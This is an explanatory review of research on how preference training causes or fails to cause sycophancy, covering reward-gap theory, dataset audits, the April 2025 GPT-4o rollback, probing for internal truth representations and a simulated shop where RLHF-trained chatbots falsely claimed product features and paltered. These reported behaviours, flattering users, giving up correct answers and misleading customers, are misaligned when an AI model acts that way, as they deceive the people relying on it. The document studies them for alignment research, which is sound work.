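Real choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, so the gap can have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers where the log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 on average, but the learned reward favours correction by 0.07. They also prove that if all the relevant probabilities, real and predicted, lie between 10% and 90%, an average prediction error of 2 percentage points can lower the gap by at most 0.22.

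A reward model can learn to score answers highly for agreeing with the user, whether the user thinks a tax is too high or too low. Balancing the political views in the data would therefore not remove this bias.

### Why evaluators might favour agreement

Some evaluators may choose an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief. Others may share the belief and think the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared belief has the strongest effect when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the evaluator then holds the misconception in the prompt. They predict, but don't test, that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on independent evaluators' ratings.

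*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the conjecture from an audit of three public datasets. A language model graded how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. On 299 examples, its judgements of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the human majority 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

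| Dataset | Who judged | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid claims about moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The last column fits the conjecture fairly well, since Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. The figures for all claims fit less well, because HH-RLHF has the largest gap. The datasets also differ in their instructions, their subjects and the models that wrote the answers. So testing the conjecture properly would require an experiment that varied who rated the same answers.

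Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it concerns valid claims, where agreement is appropriate. But a small preference can still matter after optimisation. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Leaving out ties, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. If the same gap applied to false claims, training with β = 0.25 would raise the rate of agreement with them from 20% to about 51%. Whether it does apply to them seems to vary from one dataset to another.

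### Measuring the gap in reward models

Shapira and colleagues also looked for the gap in three open reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can.

For each prompt, researchers had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user's view and 64 that put accuracy first. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

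The researchers then split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement and applied best-of-N to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. The same language model was also more sycophantic with PPO training than without it.

The opposite trends are partly built into the test, because the reward model that sorted the prompts also chose the answers. More usefully, a gap measured on one model's answers predicted what would happen with another's. The figure of 30–40% is less certain, because the two sets of instructions probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Agreeing with the user is also hardly a mistake on one of the prompts, which asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

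### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false view. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps the agreement rate from rising above the reference model's:

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over corrections. In the example with a constant gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 at every β, and the agreement rate stays at 20%. Of all the models that meet this condition, the penalised model has the smallest KL divergence from the one ordinary training would produce, so in that sense the penalty preserves as much as possible of what training achieves.

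Nobody has tested this exact penalty in a full training run. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Shapira and colleagues do not determine whether their smaller correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

The penalty also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Users often imply their views without stating them, and it can be hard to tell a neutral answer from a mild endorsement. Strong optimisation would then favour answers that endorse the user's view in ways the detector misses. Developers would also need to know which views are false, because penalising all agreement would discourage the model from confirming what users get right. For contested or specialised claims, evaluators may again be unable to check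 the answer. The penalty also only stops agreement from rising, so a reference model that is already sycophantic would stay that way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports from users soon afterward that the model flattered them excessively and supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

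OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a statement the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

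OpenAI has published neits weights nor its scores, but invented numbers can show how this could happen. Suppose agreeing with a false view scores 0.4 points lower than correcting it on the main signal, but 1 point higher on user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 90% and user ratings 10%, agreement scores 0.26 lower overall. If the weights are 60% and 40%, it scores 0.16 higher. For a model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time, training with β = 0.25 would lower that rate to 8% in the first case and raise it to 32% in the second.

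OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop it:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy.

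OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because they relied on much the same thing as the new reward signal, users' immediate approval. As in the simulated shop, users can approve of an answer before they learn its consequences.

OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. It also committed to giving more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let some users volunteer to test certain updates early. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to its training methods and to the model's standing instructions.

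This is the clearest public case of the problem in a widely used product. The ratings came from people judging answers to their own prompts, as in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison that removed only the user ratings. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much.

### Measurements from 2026

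Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 released models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The researchers sent each model messages written to invite agreement with claims, most of which needed correction or qualification. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so a model can go through modern training without becoming strongly sycophantic. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for the older GPT-4o Mini.

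These figures cannot show whether preference training is the cause because the researchers did not compare the finished models with versions from before that stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with three small open models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Their three tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, its agreement with users' opinions, and its flattering or evasive responses to requests for personal advice.

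| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised training | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
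| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from the final stage of training, which used checkable rewards.

This is strong evidence that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in these three models. It is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which predicts a rise only when the reward favours agreement and allows for a fall when it doesn't. Percentage points can understate the effect when a model already agrees most of the time. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% on opinions roughly doubled the odds of agreement, and the same change in odds would raise a rate of 20% to about 34%. But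 this understatement does not explain the five cases in which preference training lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and separated two behaviours that earlier studies had often combined: shifting towards an answer that the user suggests in the question, and giving up an answer when the user challenges it. Pretrained models already shifted towards suggested answers, but most of those tested in conversation kept their answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained version. This increase was already present after supervised training, and preference training then made giving up correct answers less frequent in Tülu 3 and more frequent in OLMo 2.

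Their results also cast doubt on the idea that certainty protects a model from sycophancy. When the user replied with a different answer, OLMo 2 abandoned all the correct answers it had been most confident in. A model can therefore be nearly certain when it answers alone and still agree often once the user objects. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, p is the rate of agreement after the user has spoken, so training still has plenty of agreement to amplify in such a model.

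Neither study rules out an indirect effect of preference training. Yang and colleagues point out that leading models, which had already been through preference training, wrote much of the supervised training data for the open models. The open models could have learned sycophancy by imitating them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a reward can cause sycophancy. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using a language model as the evaluator. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they trained one copy using a rubric that favoured the value and another using a rubric that favoured its opposite. One rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

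After 10 training steps, inappropriate agreement was on average 0.3 percentage points higher in the copies whose rubrics favoured the values. After 1,000 steps, the difference had grown to 3 points (39.9% compared with 36.9%) and was positive for all 20 values. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences in both directions. The theory predicts a growing difference when the reward favours agreement, but the rubrics came from a language model, so the experiment cannot show how much sycophancy human evaluators have caused.

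## Whether preference training changes what a model represents as true

Suppose a shop's chatbot learns to tell customers that a television has 8K resolution when the shop's product list shows that it doesn't. Training may have changed only what the chatbot says, so that it still represents the television as lacking 8K, or it may have changed how the chatbot interprets the list, so that it now represents the false claim as true. Customers get the same answer either way, but the difference matters to developers because correct information that remains inside the model can help them detect or fix the false answers.

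The mathematics of preference training covers only the probabilities of answers, so researchers have to measure whether training changes a model's internal beliefs, meaning only what it represents as true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ask whether language models have beliefs and how to measure them. In the journal version, they reject several arguments that such models cannot have beliefs and treat the question as empirical.

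### Three ways to estimate internal belief

The simplest method is to ask a neutral multiple-choice question and record the probability the model assigns to each option. If researchers ask the chatbot whether the television has 8K and it assigns 90% to "no", they estimate its belief that the television has 8K at 10%.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that asking a model whether its own statements were truthful was a strong way to detect lies, including lies that researchers had fine-tuned the model to tell. This method averaged 0.82 on AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen lie. Guessing scores 0.5, and Anthropic's best technique reached 0.88. But the fine-tuning had not taught these models to defend their lies consistently in other contexts. The method also relies on the model's multiple-choice answers, so it would be useless if training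 changed the model's answers in every format.

A probe looks for the information inside the network. Researchers run the model on many true and false statements and record its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. In one common method, they subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones:

t = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements

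A new statement with activations h gets the score σ(h · t), where h · t multiplies the two lists of numbers term by term and adds the results. The score is high if the activations point in the "true" direction. A probe can therefore find information that the model leaves out of its answers.

A probe will use anything that separates the true statements from the false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two probing methods, one by Azaria and Mitchell that learns from labelled statements and one by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the work, they report that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways on LLaMA 30B. For example, probes trained on affirmative statements did not transfer to negated ones.

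They also argue that these methods are unlikely to succeed for conceptual reasons, even if models do have beliefs. For example, the method without labels looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores, as truth does. A probe could also meet this requirement by tracking what most people think, since people who think that muscle turns into fat also reject the statement that it doesn't.

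Later work addresses part of this criticism. Bürger and colleagues found that two directions together handle negated statements where one direction fails. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions in existing methods and proposes a probe that can sort statements into more than two classes. The shop needs something like this because its product list may not mention a feature at all.

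The third method is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another. In steering, they add a direction such as t to the activations. A successful intervention shows that the altered activations affect the output, which a probe can't show because it only detects whether information is present. But an intervention could change the answer without changing what the model represents about the statement, for example by making the model more likely to write the word "TRUE".

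### What stays the same after training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that representations of truth survive post-training. It compares pretrained models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families.

To locate factual knowledge, the researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on both, then reran it on the false statement with the activation at one layer and word copied from the true statement. If this made the model more likely to call the false statement true, they took that layer and word as a place where the knowledge is stored. They repeated this for every layer and word to map where the knowledge is stored.

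For Llama, the maps of the pretrained and fully trained models had correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements, although individual locations differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A map shows where information affects the answer, but not what the information is.

Du and colleagues then copied activations between models. Activations from the pretrained model nearly always worked in the trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed. The researchers conclude that later training keeps the old representations of knowledge usable and also develops new ones.

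The truth directions of the two models were also very similar. The table shows how well probes and steering directions from each model worked in the fully trained Llama model. A steering effect of about 0.9 would turn a 90% probability of "FALSE" into a 90% probability of "TRUE".

| Statements about | Accuracy, trained model's own probe | Accuracy, pretrained model's probe | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, pretrained direction |
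|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The method can detect a change when there is one. Du and colleagues applied much the same analysis to refusals of harmful requests and found that training had changed the refusal direction far more than the truth direction. Removing the trained model's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the pretrained model's refusal direction from it only cut them to 95%.

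This is good evidence that training leaves the representation of simple facts largely intact. It is weaker evidence about RLHF in particular, because the fully trained models had gone through every stage of training. Du and colleagues also tested models with supervised training only, but different developers had trained them on different data, so comparing them with the fully trained models does not isolate the effect of preference training.

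Feedback is also unlikely to have pushed the model towards error on these statements, since few evaluators would reward a chatbot for saying that Seattle is in France. Du and colleagues found similar results with 55 pairs of statements based on facts in the supervised training data, but these were not common misconceptions either.

Another limitation is that they measured their truth direction at the end of a prompt with four worked examples, just before the model was due to write "TRUE" or "FALSE". When the model answers correctly, it prepares to write "TRUE" whenever it represents a statement as true, so the direction may partly reflect the coming word. It may therefore fail to reveal what a model represents while it is saying something false.

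### Claims that no longer follow the product list

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined a case where training did reward false claims. The title draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is.

The setting is the simulated shop from the hindsight experiments. For each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, the researchers took the cheapest of the three products and varied what the chatbot's list said about the feature the customer wanted. The feature was present, absent or not specified. A language model then judged what the chatbot had told the customer. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

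| What the list said about the feature | Chatbot claimed it was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the feature was absent, the share of answers that correctly stated its absence fell from 61.9% to 25.8%. Llama-2-7B changed similarly, with positive claims about absent features rising from 18.8% to 70.9%.

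These figures show that the chatbot's claims became less accurate, but not whether its beliefs did. The researchers therefore also asked the model about the feature in a multiple-choice format and used the probability of the first token of its reply as its belief, p. They wrote y = 1 when the chatbot told the customer that the claim was true and y = 0 when it said the claim was false, and defined:

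Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. It is also 0 for a model that always claims the opposite of what it believes, because its claims depend on its beliefs just as closely as an honest model's do. The correlation between beliefs and claims is positive for the honest model and negative for the lying one.

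A hypothetical example shows what the index adds. Suppose half of the products have a feature, and the model assigns a 90% probability to its presence in those products and 10% in the rest. At first, the model claims the feature is present in 90% of the products that have it and 10% of those that don't. The correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 0.8, so the index is 0.2.

Suppose training leaves these beliefs unchanged but raises the claims to 98% and 70%. The correlation falls to 0.38 and the index rises to 0.62. Training might instead make the model believe that 70% of the products without the feature have it. If its claims still follow its beliefs as closely as before, the index rises only to 0.31, even though the customer hears many more false claims.

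In the experiment, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Positive claims about a feature increased most where the model's multiple-choice answers gave that feature a low probability. Liang and colleagues infer that the model had mostly lost its commitment to reporting the truth and had not become confused about what was true.

That reading is reasonable, but the index is imperfect evidence for it. In the example of confusion, the index rises from 0.2 to 0.31 only because positive claims have become so common that the correlation falls. The belief measure also depends on the model answering a test question more candidly than it answers a customer. Finally, the prompt lists the relevant fact, so the experiment shows that the model can still read it there, but not that its stored knowledge has survived.

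The inference fits best when the feature is listed as absent. When the list omits the feature, the chatbot has no fact to conceal. It makes a baseless claim, which is closer to Frankfurt's description of bullshit than to a lie.

### Misleading people with true statements

Liang and colleagues also counted several kinds of misleading answer, including paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. In one of their examples, an investment adviser mentions a fund's historically strong returns but not its high risks.

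Paltering became much more common in the shop after RLHF, and more harmful. With the other misleading styles held constant, a paltering answer was associated with a drop in the customer's utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Measures of belief can miss deception that relies on true but misleading statements. The model may represent the statement about past returns as true, and it is true, so belief and claim agree. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, reports that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false, which challenges the use of truth probes as general detectors of deception.

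### How far the shop results generalise

The chatbots in this experiment came from the hindsight experiments by Liang and colleagues. Their training was RLHF only in a loose sense, because the feedback came from a language model instead of humans. That model judged the conversations before seeing the outcome, so the chatbots were not penalised for false claims that sounded helpful. Commercial developers usually combine several reward signals, some of which penalise errors.

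The chatbots were also small and had trained on a single task, and their behaviour changed much less outside it. In the shop, the rates of four misleading styles, including paltering and claims without evidence, rose by 27 to 58 percentage points. They rose by about 8 to 10 points on a new set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, and by about 4 to 10 points on political questions. A language model classified the responses, and people who checked samples of its judgements often disagreed with one another about what counted as misleading.

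Results on TrustLLM, a collection of tests unrelated to shopping, support the same conclusion. After RLHF on the shopping task, Llama-3-8B's average score for avoiding hallucinations fell from 0.44 to 0.43, and its rate of sycophancy on questions of preference rose from 68.5% to 70.0%. These figures should have changed more if the model had stopped tracking truth in general. It seems to have learned mainly how to sell things, and to have carried some of that habit over to other advice.

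The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training for immediate satisfaction can make a model's answers differ from those it can give in another format. It does not estimate how often this happens in commercial assistants.

### When a user states a wrong opinion

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside models when a user's opinion leads them to a wrong answer. The researchers gave seven models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, along with a wrong suggestion such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%.

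To see how this happens, the researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at each earlier layer. It shows roughly which option the model would choose if processing stopped there. They scored each option x from its raw output score:

decision score = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

An option therefore gets 1 if it is the model's favourite at that layer and 0 if it is the least favoured.

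When the user gave no opinion, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started to favour the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19 of its 32. When the user gave one, the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer, and it favoured the user's answer from about layer 19. This doesn't fit a model that first settles on the correct answer and then switches to the user's just before it replies.

But the logit lens shows only how the model's choice of answer develops. A model could represent C as correct in a form that the output step does not pick up, while the scores for the four options already favour B. The lack of a preference for C is therefore stronger evidence about how the model arrives at its answer than about what information it contains.

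Wang and colleagues also copied activations between runs with and without the opinion. Copying them from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction made the model agree with wrong answers that were not suggested in its prompt. However, they copied Llama's activations at layer 32, the last layer, where the activations already largely determine the answer. The experiment confirms that these activations affect the output, but it cannot show where the change began.

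Users' claims about their own expertise hardly affected how often the models agreed with them. For any one model, the rate of agreement varied by at most 4.4 points between users who introduced themselves as beginners and those who claimed to be experts. If the models had been treating the user's opinion as evidence, they should have given an expert's opinion more weight than a beginner's. Their agreement therefore looks more like a response to the suggestion itself than a considered change of mind.

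The study does not compare models before and after preference training, so it cannot show that RLHF caused the pattern in Llama, only that the pattern exists in a model that has been through later training. Preference training may not be necessary for the pattern, because Wang and colleagues list three of the seven models, OPT, Falcon and Pythia, without the "instruct" label that usually marks further training.

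### Whether a probe can recognise a sycophantic answer

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compare models before and after further training. They built probes for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others.

They then tested the probes on sycophantic answers. They asked the model science and mathematics questions with no other context and treated its answers as its beliefs. They asked again after a user claimed relevant expertise and suggested an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the new answer a sycophantic lie and paired it with a case where the model kept its original answer.

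Probes trained on the five kinds of truth barely detected these sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But a probe trained on all the kinds of data, including sycophantic lies, did well on every kind. The activations therefore contained information separating the sycophantic answers from the others that the ordinary truth probes did not pick up.

Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, some shared across many subjects and others specific to one. This helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether truth probes generalise. A probe trained on one subject may pick up a mixture of general and specific directions, and so fail on others even though a general direction exists.

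Training after pretraining made sycophantic lies look less like other falsehoods in the models' internal representations. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained versions of both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

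This is compatible with Du and colleagues' results, because the direction that separates plain true statements from plain false ones can persist while the model changes how it represents answers given under social pressure. But here too, "later training" combines several stages. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they do not test whether it causes the behaviour, and preference training often fails to increase sycophancy.

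It is also unclear whether these answers are lies. If a user with a doctorate in mathematics says the answer is A, it could be sensible to believe them. Wang and colleagues found that the user's expertise hardly matters, which counts against this explanation, but they tested different models and did not examine individual answers.

The two sets of steering results are harder to reconcile. Du and colleagues could nearly reverse a model's verdict on whether a statement was true. Ying and colleagues measured how steering changed an 8-billion-parameter model's preference for correct over wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one subject improved the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction worsened them by about 7%. The methods differ in several ways, but a direction that controls whether a model labels a statement "TRUE" may have little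 influence on which facts the model gives when answering questions.

### Context can change what a probe measures

A probe that measured a stable belief should give much the same reading for a fact in any conversation. Ying and colleagues tested this by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counting true statements as lies, because the user expected falsehoods. The ordinary truth probes performed close to chance. Reversing the labels would still leave them close to chance, so under this instruction the probes could barely separate true statements from false ones.

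*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This mostly affects information relevant to the conversation, while generic facts usually keep their status. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

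One interpretation is that these probes never measured belief. Another is that a model represents what is true within the conversation separately from what is true outside it, much as people can reason within a story or a role without changing their minds about the world. Either way, a probe reading from a neutral prompt doesn't show what a model represents after ten messages from an insistent user.

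### Agreement about facts and agreement about opinions

Sycophancy about an opinion differs from sycophancy about a fact because there may be no correct answer for the model to withhold. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested whether models represent the two in the same way. In each conversation, the user objected to the assistant's previous reply, which had either corrected a false claim or taken a neutral position on a matter of opinion. They then trained probes to detect whether the model gave in.

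| Model | Probe trained on | AUROC on factual sycophancy | AUROC on opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, the probes transferred well, and the steering directions for the two kinds of sycophancy were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). In Llama, the probes transferred poorly and the similarity was −0.11. Steering with separate directions also worked better in Llama than steering with a combined one, reducing opinion sycophancy to 7% rather than 14% and factual sycophancy to 9% rather than 11%.

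If Gemma represents giving in about a fact much as it represents giving in about an opinion, a sycophancy probe in that model probably detects agreement or giving in more than falsehood. A high reading would not prove that the model represents its answer as false. Falsehood might play a larger part in Llama, but the two sets of conversations could also differ in ways unrelated to truth. Baez and colleagues controlled for length, topic and the wording of the objection, but accept that subtle differences probably remain.

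They also recorded the activations after the model had finished its reply. By then, the reply showed whether the model had given in, so the probes may partly have detected what the model had just written. The steering results give better evidence that the directions influence behaviour.

### Whether "it knows but does not say" fits

This phrase describes the shop's chatbot fairly well when its list marks a feature as absent, because the model can report that fact in a multiple-choice test but tells the customer something else. It doesn't fit cases where the list has no entry for the feature, because the model has no fact to report. It also doesn't fit paltering, where everything the model tells the customer may be true.

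The idea that a model knows the truth and hides it fits sycophantic answers only in part. Many models would have given the correct answer if the user had said nothing, so in that sense they know it. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models did not form a preference for that answer once the user had spoken. Ying and colleagues' probe shows that sycophantic answers are still marked as different in some way, but not that the model works out the truth and then decides to hide it. It would be more accurate to say that the model has information which it uses in one context and not in another.

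If evaluators share a misconception, preference training might eventually teach a model to represent it as true, a possibility that none of these experiments tests well. The model would then be honest but wrong, and a search for hidden knowledge would find nothing. Du and colleagues' finding of stable truth directions doesn't rule this out, because a model can keep the same direction for truth and still represent a particular false claim as true.

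### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would take a model just before preference training and train two copies of it with RLHF, using the same prompts, answers and settings. Ordinary evaluators would judge the answers for one copy, and people who had checked the facts would judge them for the other. Any difference between the copies would then come from the feedback and not from the extra training.

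The test questions should be contested but checkable, such as whether muscle can turn into fat. Some should concern misconceptions that the evaluators share, and others should concern errors that they usually catch. The researchers would then apply all three measures to each copy and to the original model. For the third, they would copy activations from the trained model, as it processes a claim, into the original model and see which answer results. The main possibilities predict different results on misconceptions:

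| What RLHF changed | Answer to a user | Neutral multiple-choice answer | Probe for truth | Original model's answer with copied activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the model says | False | Correct | Marks the misconception as false | Correct |
| What it represents as true | False | False | Marks the misconception as true | False |
| How it responds to a user's opinion | False only after the user states it | Correct | Changes when the user states the opinion | Correct, unless copied after the user's opinion |

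The probe would need training on questions where the truth and popular belief differ, or it might track popularity instead of truth. The copying test would need a comparison with uncontested facts. Du and colleagues found that activations copied from a trained model into its pretrained version often fail to work even for simple statements, so failure on misconceptions would be informative only if copying worked for uncontested facts.

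Researchers could run a first version with the Tülu 3 and OLMo models that Yang and colleagues compared before and after preference training. This would show the effect of preference training as a whole, but would not isolate the effect of the evaluators' mistakes. To isolate that, researchers would have to train the second copy on checked judgements.

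## How deep the change in behaviour and values goes

People often call preference training "superficial", which can mean at least four things. A change can be superficial in one of these senses and deep in another. The finding that truth directions mostly survive later training seems to fit the view that preference training is superficial.

| Meaning of "superficial" | How to test it | A superficial change in this sense that is deep in another |
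|---|---|---|
| Only the style of answers changes | Compare what the answers claim, or how often they are right | A cautious tone that appears on every subject and survives retraining |
| The model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) change little | Measure the difference, or the information needed to describe it | A tiny adjustment that makes a shop's chatbot lie about every product |
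| Further training easily undoes the change | Train the model on opposite examples | Skill at spotting misread statistics that a little more training wipes out |
| The change does not carry over to new situations | Try unfamiliar tasks and roles | Lasting honesty about essays in a model that still lies about televisions |

A developer who wants a model to be honest needs the change from training to last and to carry over to new situations, but the number of parameters that changed may not matter.

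### Whether training mainly changes style

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. They tested this by training a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning or preference data. Crowdworkers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models, and judged its answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4.

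This is good evidence that a model can learn from very few examples to write answers people like. The model did less well on harmful requests. Thirteen of the training examples involved toxic or malicious prompts. In testing, the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared chat models with their pretrained versions token by token. At each step of a chat model's answer, they gave the text so far to the pretrained version and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. Llama 2 7B and its RLHF-trained chat version had the same first choice 77.7% of the time. In three pairs of models, only 5–7% of the chat model's tokens fell outside the pretrained model's top three. Many of these were stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or belonged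 to refusals and safety warnings. Lin and colleagues also got pretrained models to act as assistants by putting instructions and three well-written examples in the prompt. On their tests, this method matched or beat some models that had gone through supervised training or RLHF.

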